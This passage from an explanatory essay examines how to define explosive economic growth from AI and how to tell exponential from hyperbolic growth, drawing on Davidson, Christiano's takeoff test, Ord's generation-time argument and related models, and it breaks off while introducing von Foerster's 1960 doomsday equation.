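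Hardware can also improve in ways that a count of peak operations doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6× in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6×.

This reply is weakest where it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has depended on continued growth in compute, partly because researchers need compute to test ideas. If algorithmic progress slows when hardware growth does, the ceilings matter more than they do in a calculation that holds power fixed and keeps algorithms improving at a constant rate. No one has observed algorithmic progress during a long halt in compute growth, so the size of the effect is unknown.

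For now, AI compute is growing very fast and roughly exponentially, so it follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. At current rates, it would reach limits of money, electricity and chips in the 2030s. Explosive growth would require doubling times that keep shrinking, but the doubling time of new chip capacity has lengthened from under five months in 2023 to about nine months since 2024.

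## Setting a threshold for explosive economic growth

A growth rate that is routine for AI compute would be unprecedented for a whole economy, so a threshold for explosive economic growth has to be based on the history of output. The usual threshold, adopted in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), is growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30 percent a year. Other writers use 20 percent, measure output per person, or require the growth to last ten years, so whether a given future counts as explosive can depend on the definition.

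### The definitions in use

Davidson asks whether "> 30% annual growth of gross world product" will occur by 2100. According to the estimates he uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold increase.

Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as software with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that such software "makes growth go 10x faster". The world economy grows at 2 to 3 percent a year, so that means 20 to 30 percent. Unusually, her definition requires this rate only if people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. This allows for slow adoption but makes the definition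 hard to check, because statisticians can only record what people actually did with the software.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require annual real GWP to exceed "130% of its maximum value over all previous years". While the economy grows steadily, that maximum is last year's output, so the condition matches Davidson's. The two differ only after output has fallen.

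In the 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, "sustained for at least a decade". Clancy applies this to output per person, which grew by about 2 percent a year, and so discusses 20 percent. Besiroglu also mentions 20 percent, but for GWP, which grew by about 3 percent a year, so ten times that rate would be 30 percent. The threshold therefore depends on whether the definition is applied to output per person or to GWP. Over a decade, 20 percent growth multiplies output by 6.2 and 30 percent growth multiplies it by 13.8.

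### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test to define a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. A takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within one year, as Kokotajlo quotes him in an article for AI Impacts. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

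Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. An economy passes the test if it spends enough time at the lower speed before it reaches the higher one. "Slow" is relative here, since an economy that passes by doubling in four years and then in one will end up growing far faster than Davidson's threshold.

Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of past world output, looking for any period in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. In the clearer one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years.

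Gradual progress in AI could still fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows very fast, it barely affects the total until shortly before it dominates.

A calculation in a reply to the post shows how fast AI output would have to grow to fail the test. Suppose AI can replace human workers completely, so total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output. With a little ordinary growth in human output, total output more than doubles over those four years, so the economy passes the test because it completes a four-year doubling before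 its first one-year doubling.

The economy fails the test if AI output quadruples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about half of human output. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, the economy has grown by only about 67 percent in the preceding four years. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether AI output triples or quadruples each year, even if the technology improves smoothly in both cases.

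### World or country, total or per person

Davidson, Cotra, Christiano, and Erdil and Besiroglu all define their terms for the world economy, which makes the definitions hard to meet for a boom that starts in one place. If a country that produces a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent while the rest grew by 3 percent, world growth would be just under 10 percent. If the country grew by 40 percent a year instead, and relative prices stayed fixed, world growth would take almost seven years to reach 30 percent, because the country would first have to produce nearly three quarters of world output.

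That delay matters to anyone who wants a warning. Davidson argues that explosive growth needs only one country to remove the obstacles to it. That may be true in the long run, but people in that country would notice the growth several years before the world figures crossed the threshold. He also reports the economist Anton Korinek's suggestion that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy trading with it did not. A forecaster would have to say whether GWP includes the virtual economy.

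The choice between total output and output per person makes little difference at high growth rates. If population grows by 1 percent a year, total growth of 30 percent is 28.7 percent per person. The choice matters much more when the threshold is defined as ten times the baseline growth rate, because a baseline of 2 percent gives a threshold of 20 percent and a baseline of 3 percent gives 30 percent. Davidson chose GWP because he was forecasting it and because he thinks the GWP series provides the strongest argument for explosive growth. The second reason is a little awkward, since a sceptic could likewise choose output per person because it best supports the case against explosive growth.

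### What "sustained" means

Under Davidson's definition, growth has to pass the threshold for only one year to count as explosive, and he asks when the "first year of explosive growth" will come. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition also applies to a single year, while Besiroglu and Clancy require ten years. Economists who study single countries have used periods shorter than ten years. For example, *Takeoffs* (2010) counts a takeoff as sustained if it lasts at least eight.

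"Sustained for a decade" could mean that growth exceeds the threshold every year, or that it does so on average. An economy that grows by 35 percent a year for nine years and by 5 percent in the tenth averages 31.7 percent, but it fails if every year has to exceed the threshold. The average is usually the better choice, because one slow year shouldn't disqualify a decade in which output multiplied almost sixteenfold.

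Requiring fast growth to last for a long period excludes flukes but delays the answer. Nobody could confirm a decade of 30 percent annual growth until output was 13.8 times as large. A government that wanted time to prepare would need a shorter test, even if it produced some false alarms.

### Measured output and welfare

Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as favourable as those in today's richest economies. For example, the agencies must count new kinds of product and take samples often enough. If an economy grows 30 percent a year, it becomes 3.7 times as large in five years, so a basket of goods updated only every five years would soon be badly out of date.

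Even good statistics can miss large gains in welfare. Clancy expects that some sectors may see explosive progress but become cheap and shrink to a small share of GDP if people do not want much more of what they produce. Suppose the price of legal advice fell by 99 percent and people used ten times as much. Spending on it would fall by 90 percent, and later improvements would add much less to measured growth, however useful they were to clients.

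Output can also grow while many people become poorer. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. Whether most people gained would depend on who owned the machines or how governments shared the proceeds, which a GWP threshold does not measure.

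### Why the highest earlier value matters

After a crash, an economy can grow very fast just by returning to where it was. If output falls by a fraction d and recovers completely in the next year, growth in that year is

d / (1 − d)

which exceeds 30 percent whenever the fall was greater than about 23 percent. A war that cut world output by 40 percent, followed by a full recovery in one year, would produce growth of 67 percent. Davidson's definition, read literally, would count that year as explosive, though people would only be as rich as they had been two years before.

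Under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, output has to exceed 130 percent of its prewar level. If the war had cut output to 60 percent of that level, output would have to grow by 117 percent in a single year, so reconstruction alone could not qualify. Economists who study growth accelerations in single countries often use a similar rule, requiring output to pass its earlier peak.

The clause can delay recognition of a real acceleration. Suppose output falls by 30 percent and then grows by 35 percent a year because AI systems are doing a growing share of the work. From an earlier peak of 100, output falls to 70 and then rises to 94.5, 127.6 and 172.2. Only the last figure is more than 30 percent above every earlier one, so growth first meets the definition in the third year. A two-year delay is a small drawback for a rule that excludes every recovery, particularly as a 30 percent fall in world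 output would be a catastrophe that nobody could overlook.

Christiano's wording has no such clause. If a disaster halved world output and the economy recovered within a year, output would have doubled in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, and the recovery would count as a fast takeoff under his test. Kokotajlo discusses a milder example from the Middle Ages. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but it had declined over the previous two centuries, and he notes that this may be a different kind of case from the ones that interest him.

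### Hard cases

Davidson reports that China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018. That growth multiplied GDP about 38 times in forty years, an increase that would take less than 14 years at 30 percent a year. If the whole world grew at China's rate, it would still fall short of every growth threshold described here, though it would satisfy the first half of Christiano's eight-year version. Besiroglu cites China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as precedents for very high growth. But these economies were catching up by adopting methods that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do.

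Guyana, a country of under a million people, grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 as oil production from its offshore fields increased. That is twice Davidson's rate, but it added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth. Applying the threshold to the world economy therefore excludes Guyana. Requiring the growth to last two or three years would not, because Guyana's output grew by double-digit percentages every year from 2020 to 2024. Requiring a longer period would probably exclude most such booms too, since *Takeoffs* finds that growth spurts are less likely to last eight years in countries that depend heavily on commodities. Guyana's GDP also includes oil revenue that goes to foreign companies, because GDP counts production where it takes place.

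The table below shows five paths for the world economy over thirty years. Growth is 3 percent in every year that the first column does not cover.

| Path of the world economy | Davidson | Erdil and Besiroglu | Clancy and Besiroglu | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% a year throughout, China's average | No | No | No | 15 |
| A 40% fall, then full recovery in one year | Yes | No | No | 2.3 |
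| One year at 31% | Yes | Yes | No | 3.1 |
| 15% a year throughout | No | No | No | 66 |
| Just over 30% a year throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,600 |

A single year of 31 percent growth leaves output about 27 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, equal to about eight years of ordinary growth. That would be extraordinary, but afterwards the economy would again double every 23 years. The classification is also fragile, because a later revision of the figure from 31 percent to 29 would mean that the year no longer counted as explosive growth.

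Steady growth of 15 percent a year is the most troublesome case. It stays below the 20 percent line and takes five years to double output, which is too slow for Christiano's four-year doubling, yet it makes the world 66 times as rich in thirty years. A decade at 30 percent followed by two decades at 3 percent would pass every growth threshold but leave the world only 25 times as rich. The total increase is therefore a better measure than the peak rate of how different the world will be in 2056.

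An economy that grew at just over 30 percent a year indefinitely would be explosive by rate, because it would pass the threshold used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, which is growth above 30 percent. It would not be explosive by shape, because its growth rate would never rise after the initial jump from 3 percent. After a century it would be about 250 billion times as large, but it would still take 2.6 years to double. The final event in Christiano's test, a doubling within one year, would therefore never occur.

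Some economists call growth explosive only if its path has a certain shape. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a review by Philip Trammell and Korinek that defines explosive growth as growth rates rising without bound, or output approaching infinity in finite time. Under that definition, the last path in the table would not be explosive even after a thousand years.

### For and against a round number

The best argument for a threshold such as 30 percent a year is that people can check it. Statistical agencies already publish output figures, so forecasters who disagree about much else can agree on whether growth passed 30 percent. The threshold is also far above ordinary growth. World output has grown about 3 percent a year, and even China did not sustain more than 10 percent, so a false alarm is unlikely once the definition excludes economic recoveries.

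A numerical threshold also gives policymakers an idea of how much time they have, which a forecast of "very fast growth" does not. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy grows by about 13 percent over a four-year government term. At 30 percent, it nearly triples. Changes to tax systems, pension rules and planning laws that take several years to make would be obsolete before they came into force.

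The exact threshold is arbitrary. Davidson's sequence of 0.03, 0.3, 3 and 30 percent comes partly from counting in tens, and starting at 0.02 would have put the threshold at 20 percent. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* describes the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations as a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate, so it counts as explosive by the "ten times" standard but not by a 20 or 30 percent threshold.

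A high threshold can also obscure a very large acceleration in growth. At 10 percent growth a year, the world economy would become almost eleven times as large in 25 years without meeting a 30 percent threshold. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, rejects 30 percent growth, but he thinks AI can revolutionise the world and that even a doubling of productivity "would be groundbreaking". Doubling productivity in ten years would require growth of 7.2 percent a year. If asked only whether growth will reach 30 percent, Rinehart would give the same answer as someone who expects AI to change nothing.

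The threshold does not depend on what causes the growth, but the cause affects what happens next. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research as well, so that machines can improve themselves, would make growth accelerate. Either could produce a year of 30 percent growth. Five years of growth at 30 percent would make output 3.7 times as large. If the growth rate started at 30 percent and rose by a fifth each year, output would be 6.2 times as large after the same five years.

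Output growth can also rise too late to serve as a warning. Rinehart notes that electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam power around 1920 and completed the transition only in the 1940s. If AI systems spread even a little like that, they could become very powerful well before GWP shows it. Cotra's condition about profitable use deals with this problem, but it is harder to observe, and a threshold was attractive because it could be observed. Policymakers would do better to keep the threshold and also watch a lower one, perhaps 10 percent, and direct measures of what AI systems can do.

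### How to state a claim that data can settle

Most of these difficulties disappear if a forecaster writes down what the word "explosive" leaves open.

1. Name the quantity and the data series. A claim about real GWP should say whose figures will decide it and how they adjust for prices.
2. Give the growth rate as a number. "Ten times faster" means 20 percent to one reader and 30 to another.
3. Say how long the growth must last. For a period of several years, state the total multiple, such as 13.8 times in ten years, so that nobody has to argue about averages.
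4. Compare output with its highest earlier value, so that a recovery does not count.
5. Set a deadline and say which release of the data will settle the claim, since agencies revise their figures.
6. Make any claim about the shape of growth separately. Someone who expects growth to keep accelerating could predict a higher average rate in the second five years than in the first.
7. State the cause separately too. Output data can show that growth reached 30 percent, but they cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

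The forecast "AI will bring explosive growth by mid-century" leaves nearly all of this open. People could check a more specific claim: "In at least one year before 2050, real GWP will exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, according to the World Bank's constant-price figures as published two years later." To claim sustained growth, the forecaster could add that GWP ten years after the earlier peak will be at least 13.8 times that peak.

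## Telling exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity

An economy that grows 30 percent in a single year may have settled at that rate or may still be accelerating towards infinity. The two cases differ in how the growth rate changes as the economy gets larger, which an equation with one adjustable exponent can show.

### The exponent in the growth equation

Let A be any quantity that helps to produce more of itself, such as the output of an economy or the efficiency of AI software. Growth models often assume that

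dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the continuous growth rate:

g = kA^(p−1)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1).

If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets larger. With p = 1/2, A rises roughly as the square of time. A quantity that starts out growing at 3 percent a year is growing at 1.2 percent after a century and has reached 6.25 times its original size. If p equals 1, the growth rate is k whatever the size of A, so growth is exponential. A century of continuous growth at 3 percent a year then multiplies A by about 20.

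If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and the growth is hyperbolic. The easiest way to find the path is to follow A^−(p−1), which shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. Differentiating it and replacing dA/dt with kA^p gives

d/dt [A^−(p−1)] = −(p − 1)A^−p × kA^p = −(p − 1)k

The powers of A cancel, so A^−(p−1) falls at a constant speed and must reach zero on a definite date. If A starts at A₀ with growth rate g₀, the full solution is

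A(t) = A₀ / [1 − (p − 1)g₀t]^(1/(p−1))

and the bracket reaches zero at the singularity date

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g₀)

The same formula works from any later moment. If A is now growing at rate g, it will reach infinity in a time of 1/((p − 1)g). With p = 2, that is ten years if the current growth rate is 10 percent a year, and one year if it is 100 percent.

A can reach infinity in a finite time because its doubling time shrinks by a constant factor. The first doubling takes (1 − 2^−(p−1)) × t*. Each doubling makes the growth rate 2^(p−1) times as high, so the next one takes 2^−(p−1) times as long. The doubling times form an infinite geometric series that adds up to t*.

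The table starts every quantity at a continuous growth rate of 3 percent a year.

| Exponent p | Growth rate when A is 10 times as large | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95% | 1.41 | Never |
| 1 | 3% | 1 | Never |
| 1.1 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 333 |
| 1.5 | 9.5% | 0.71 | 67 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 33 |
| 3 | 300% | 0.25 | 17 |

When p is only slightly above 1, growth is practically indistinguishable from exponential growth for a very long time. With p = 1.01 and an initial growth rate of 3 percent, A takes 3,333 years to reach infinity. After the first century, A is 21 times its original size, compared with 20 times under exponential growth, and its growth rate has risen only to 3.09 percent. Researchers who fit such curves to historical population and output therefore need very long records.

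### Solomonoff's four years

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement. The idea goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, summarises it in a toy model. Computing speeds double every two years because human researchers keep improving the chips. Suppose that AI systems running on those chips take over the research. Once the chips are twice as fast, the researchers work twice as fast too, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on:

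2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, this growth follows the power-law equation with p = 2. The first doubling takes half of the total time, which matches the formula.

This argument rests on a weak assumption, that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Ord notes that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital to continue. If each doubling takes more work than the last, doubling the researchers' speed cuts the time by less than half. If the work also doubles at each step, each doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is only exponential.

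"Doubling time" also becomes ambiguous once growth accelerates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with an illustrative value of p = 1.39. If AI software starts out improving at a rate that would double its efficiency every 4.5 months, the formula gives a singularity in 16.65 months. But the rate keeps rising, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If instead the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away.

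If improvements in the model arrive at random instead of smoothly, growth is still certain to reach infinity when p is above 1 and cannot reach it otherwise, but the date becomes uncertain. When each improvement doubles the software's efficiency and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the expected date is again 19 months away. There is a 5 percent chance that it comes within 10 months and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 32. As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in months but stays just as large relative to the time left.

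The exponent p is not the same as r, the returns to research, although some papers use the letter r for both. In the model that Li and colleagues use, p − 1 = β(r − 1), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. In their example, r is 1.386, which is close to p only because β is 1.01. If β were 0.5, the same r would give p = 1.19, and the singularity would be about twice as far away.

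### A steady 30 percent against an accelerating 3 percent

Suppose Economy A grows by 30 percent every year. Economy B starts at a continuous growth rate of 3 percent, but its exponent is 2, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If both start at a size of 1, Economy B's size after t years is

1 / (1 − 0.03t)

which reaches infinity after 33.3 years. Economy A's continuous growth rate is 26.2 percent throughout.

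| Year | Size of Economy A | Size of Economy B | Continuous growth rate of Economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 190 | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 25 | 706 | 4 | 12% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 10 | 30% |
| 33 | 5,756 | 100 | 300% |

After 25 years, three quarters of the way to its singularity, Economy B has only quadrupled, while Economy A is 706 times its original size. Economy B's growth rate passes Economy A's near year 29.5, but by then Economy A is more than 250 times as large. Economy B catches up in size only about two days before the singularity, when both are roughly 6,300 times their original size, so annual figures would never show Economy B as the larger economy.

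Almost all of Economy B's growth comes at the very end. A month before the singularity, it is 400 times its original size; a day before, about 12,000 times; and a second before, about a billion times. Economy A takes 79 years to become a billion times as large, but its formula never breaks down.

Economy B has the explosive shape from the start, but it doesn't grow by 30 percent in a single year until between years 29 and 30, when output rises from 7.7 to 10. A government that waited for Davidson's threshold would then have three years and four months left before output reached infinity. Economy B would also count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, because it completes a four-year doubling at year 29.3, before its first one-year doubling begins at year 31.3.

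Small errors in the starting growth rate greatly change the date at which output would reach infinity. If Economy B had started at 2.5 percent instead of 3 percent, its output would reach infinity after 40 years, nearly seven years later. Revisions to output data can easily be that large, and the exponent is harder to estimate than the growth rate.

### Two types of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of acceleration that people call a "singularity". In a "Type I" growth explosion, "growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time". In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Economy B's growth is a Type II explosion, and Economy A's is neither type.

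Aghion and colleagues get a Type I explosion by automating all production of goods but none of the research. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is now the yearly output of one unit of machinery. If the economy saves a share s of its output and technology improves at a constant rate g, output grows at the rate

g + sA

less an allowance for machines that wear out. Suppose that g is 2 percent, s is 25 percent and A starts at 0.2. Before depreciation, output grows by 7 percent a year. About 35 years later A has doubled and output grows by 12 percent, and after another 35 years it grows by 22 percent. The growth rate has no upper limit, but it rises at a steady pace and is finite on every date. Trammell and Korinek call this path double-exponential, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

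Automating research produces the Type II case. Better ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues solve, the stock of ideas A grows according to dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where a positive φ means existing ideas make new ones easier to find. This is the power-law equation with k = 1 and p = 1 + φ, so when φ is positive, A reaches infinity at time t*.

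Aghion and colleagues read the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of a singularity as a Type II explosion, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, dated around 2045, as Type I. Genewein and colleagues say people now apply the word "singularity" to almost any rapid takeoff of AI, including ones that involve no mathematical infinity.

### Ord's test for a singularity

The power-law equation has no room for a Type I explosion. At p = 1 the growth rate is constant, and at any higher exponent, however close to 1, A reaches infinity on a fixed date. Ord argues that this gap comes from the choice of equation. He replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), so that

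dA/dt = f(A)

and works out how long A takes to reach infinity. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from A₀ upwards gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A has a singularity on that date if the integral converges, and never reaches infinity if it diverges. The test requires f(A) to be positive at every level above A₀, since growth would otherwise stop. For kA^p with p above 1, the integral equals 1/((p − 1)g₀), the same date as before.

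Ord's main example of a case between exponential and hyperbolic growth is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so this is faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. It is only about 5.4 when A is 10^100. A therefore takes forever to reach infinity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, which is double-exponential growth.

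Suppose there are ten AI researchers at first, and the logarithm of their number doubles every ten years. There are 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10^16 after forty. The growth rate starts at 16 percent a year and doubles every decade.

An obvious objection is that A log A is a very special function. Economists regard exact exponential growth as a knife-edge case because p must equal exactly 1, and A log A falls in the tiny gap just above it. Raising log A to the power 1.01 brings back the singularity. Ord replies that the gap looks tiny only to someone who has already assumed a power law, and that A log A could arise naturally. If researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, total progress is proportional to A log A. He reports that Kurzweil defended the same equation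 on similar grounds and preferred it because it avoided infinity. But Ord concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of new ideas could easily push the process out of the gap, and on this argument alone he considers the case of minor importance.

Whether the integral converges depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but data cover only a limited range. If a 1 percent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 percent over that range, this is some evidence for an approaching singularity, but growth could still level off later. Rising growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem. If A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, Ord calculates that A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and 3 trillion-fold in two, but it would still be finite at every date.

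### The time one turn of the loop takes

In a differential equation, each improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback loops take time. An AI system that helps to design its successor has no effect on later research until somebody trains and deploys that successor, which may take months. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time. He compares it to the delay between a microphone and a loudspeaker thirty metres apart, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound has to cross the room to reach the microphone again.

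His argument begins by counting turns instead of time. If A stands at Aₙ after n turns, the next turn brings it to

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Whatever f is, a single turn adds a finite amount. After any finite number of turns, A is therefore still finite.

If every turn takes at least some minimum time, say six months, then at most two turns fit into a year and twenty into a decade. Only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gain from each turn.

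If A starts at 1 and each turn adds A², it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and then about 11 trillion after the sixth turn, three years from the start. In the matching differential equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in turns, A reaches infinity after one turn, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the turns must keep getting shorter, and fast enough that their total length is finite. This happens if each turn takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. But if the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

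With infinitely many generations, the gains may shrink from one to the next, as long as their total grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who refined Solomonoff's model, had already found that chip speeds could produce a singularity by growing quadratically with each generation, rather than exponentially, but that linear growth was not enough.

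Two examples from Ord show how little the size of the gains matters to whether growth reaches infinity. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows extraordinarily fast but never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years. The second example also shows why the classification shouldn't be taken too literally, because a year before A reaches infinity, the process would have completed about 10^200 turns and A would have gained only about 461.

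Doubling times cannot replace generation times in this test, because they depend on both the length of a turn and the size of its gain. In the example with six-month turns, the last turn multiplies A by more than three million, which is equivalent to a doubling every eight days. The doubling time would keep falling towards zero even though the turns never got shorter. Shrinking doubling times therefore show that growth is super-exponential, but not that a singularity is coming. For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

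Li and colleagues reach a matching result with a continuous equation. In their model, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software quality, but the AI systems doing the research have the software quality of a time D earlier, because deployment takes that long. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity, no matter how high the returns to research are.

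The proof divides time into intervals of length D, the delay. During the first interval, all the AI researchers come from systems that already existed at the start, so their contribution is known and finite, and software quality is still finite at the end. During the second interval, the researchers come from systems that existed during the first, so the same reasoning applies. Repeating the argument for each later interval shows that software quality never becomes infinite in finite time.

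Growth is still very fast without the singularity. If r is above 1, the logarithm of software quality is eventually multiplied by r over each delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better about six months later and a trillion times better about a year later.

The theorem applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not cover an AI system that also improved itself instantly in some other way. Ord answers a similar objection by arguing that the fastest loops cover only a small part of AI research. A system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such improvements would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Designing better training methods takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making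 equipment can take decades. This judgement about AI research could be wrong, but it is more plausible than the alternative, which requires generation times to fall to zero.

For practical purposes, the shortest possible doubling time matters more than whether the curve has a singularity. Suppose that in Solomonoff's model no doubling can take less than three months. The chips are still 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. At year four, when the original model reaches infinity, they are 32 times as fast, and afterwards their speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. If the minimum were a week, their speed would eventually grow by a factor of about 4.5 × 10^15 a year. Either minimum rules out a singularity, but people might be able to keep up with the growth only if the minimum is three months.

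### Where the formula stops working

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An equation with a singularity can describe the world only until the date of the singularity at the latest, because some factor missing from the model must change the growth before then. Physicists likewise treat singularities in their models as signs of where a theory is incomplete.

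Hyperbolic models can still be useful even though they eventually fail. An exponential model of bacteria in a dish also fails eventually, but it describes the early growth well. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of sizes, because so much of its growth happens just before it reaches infinity.

For the same reason, the date when the model of Economy B fails depends only slightly on where the limit lies. Economy B would reach a limit of 100 times its original size four months before its singularity, and a limit of a million times about 18 minutes before it. Economy A would take 18 years to reach the lower limit and 53 years to reach the higher one.

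Some limits cap the quantity itself. Trammell and Korinek note that if the number of possible technologies is finite, technological growth must eventually stop. Ord lists the best performance of silicon chips, the best performance of neural networks and gaps in the available training data among the possible ceilings for AI. He also warns that progress could stall long before reaching any of these, because of weaknesses in the system that starts the process.

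The simplest way to add a ceiling M to either kind of growth is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/M). The extra factor is close to 1 while A is small and falls to zero as A approaches M. Exponential growth then becomes the logistic curve,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

and hyperbolic growth with p = 2 becomes

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/M)

Both paths are S-shaped, but the growth rate falls from the start on the logistic curve, while on the hyperbolic version it rises until A reaches half of the ceiling and then falls.

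With a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting size, Economy A takes 35 years to go from 1 percent of the ceiling to 99 percent. Economy B covers the same range in about 3.6 years, from year 30.1 to year 33.7. The ceiling prevents the singularity at year 33.3, but that year still falls within the steepest part of Economy B's growth.

Other limits restrict the growth rate but not the level. Ord considers a minimum generation time especially likely, and he sketches how AI progress might then unfold. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human researchers. As AI systems take over the research, each turn of the loop gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and it finally levels off at whatever ceiling exists. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to make the curve S-shaped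 well before any singularity, but they say nobody knows when friction would begin to matter for automated AI research.

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Suppose engineers rate an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake. As the error rate falls from 1 percent an hour to 0.1 percent, this average rises from 100 hours to 1,000, and if errors stopped it would be infinite. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. A perfect record on a narrow set of tasks would be impressive, but it would not make the system infinitely capable.

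Early data would not show the ceiling of either S-curve. At year 30, Economy B is 10 times its original size if it has no ceiling and 9.8 times if the ceiling is 1,000. Even with perfect data up to that point, an economist could not attribute the difference of about 2 percent to a ceiling without already knowing the exponent and the starting rate almost exactly.

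## Reading the long-run economic record

Since 1960, researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the history of world population and output. The curves match thousands of years of estimates well and reach infinity in the twenty-first century. The oldest curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the world actually had about 8.3 billion people.

### The doomsday equation

That date comes from a paper that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in the journal *Science* in November 1960. In most animal populations, they reasoned, growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food and space. People can communicate, so a larger population can also cooperate better against natural dangers and improve its living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population's size. They fitted the resulting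 curve to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ and the latest from 1958, and got

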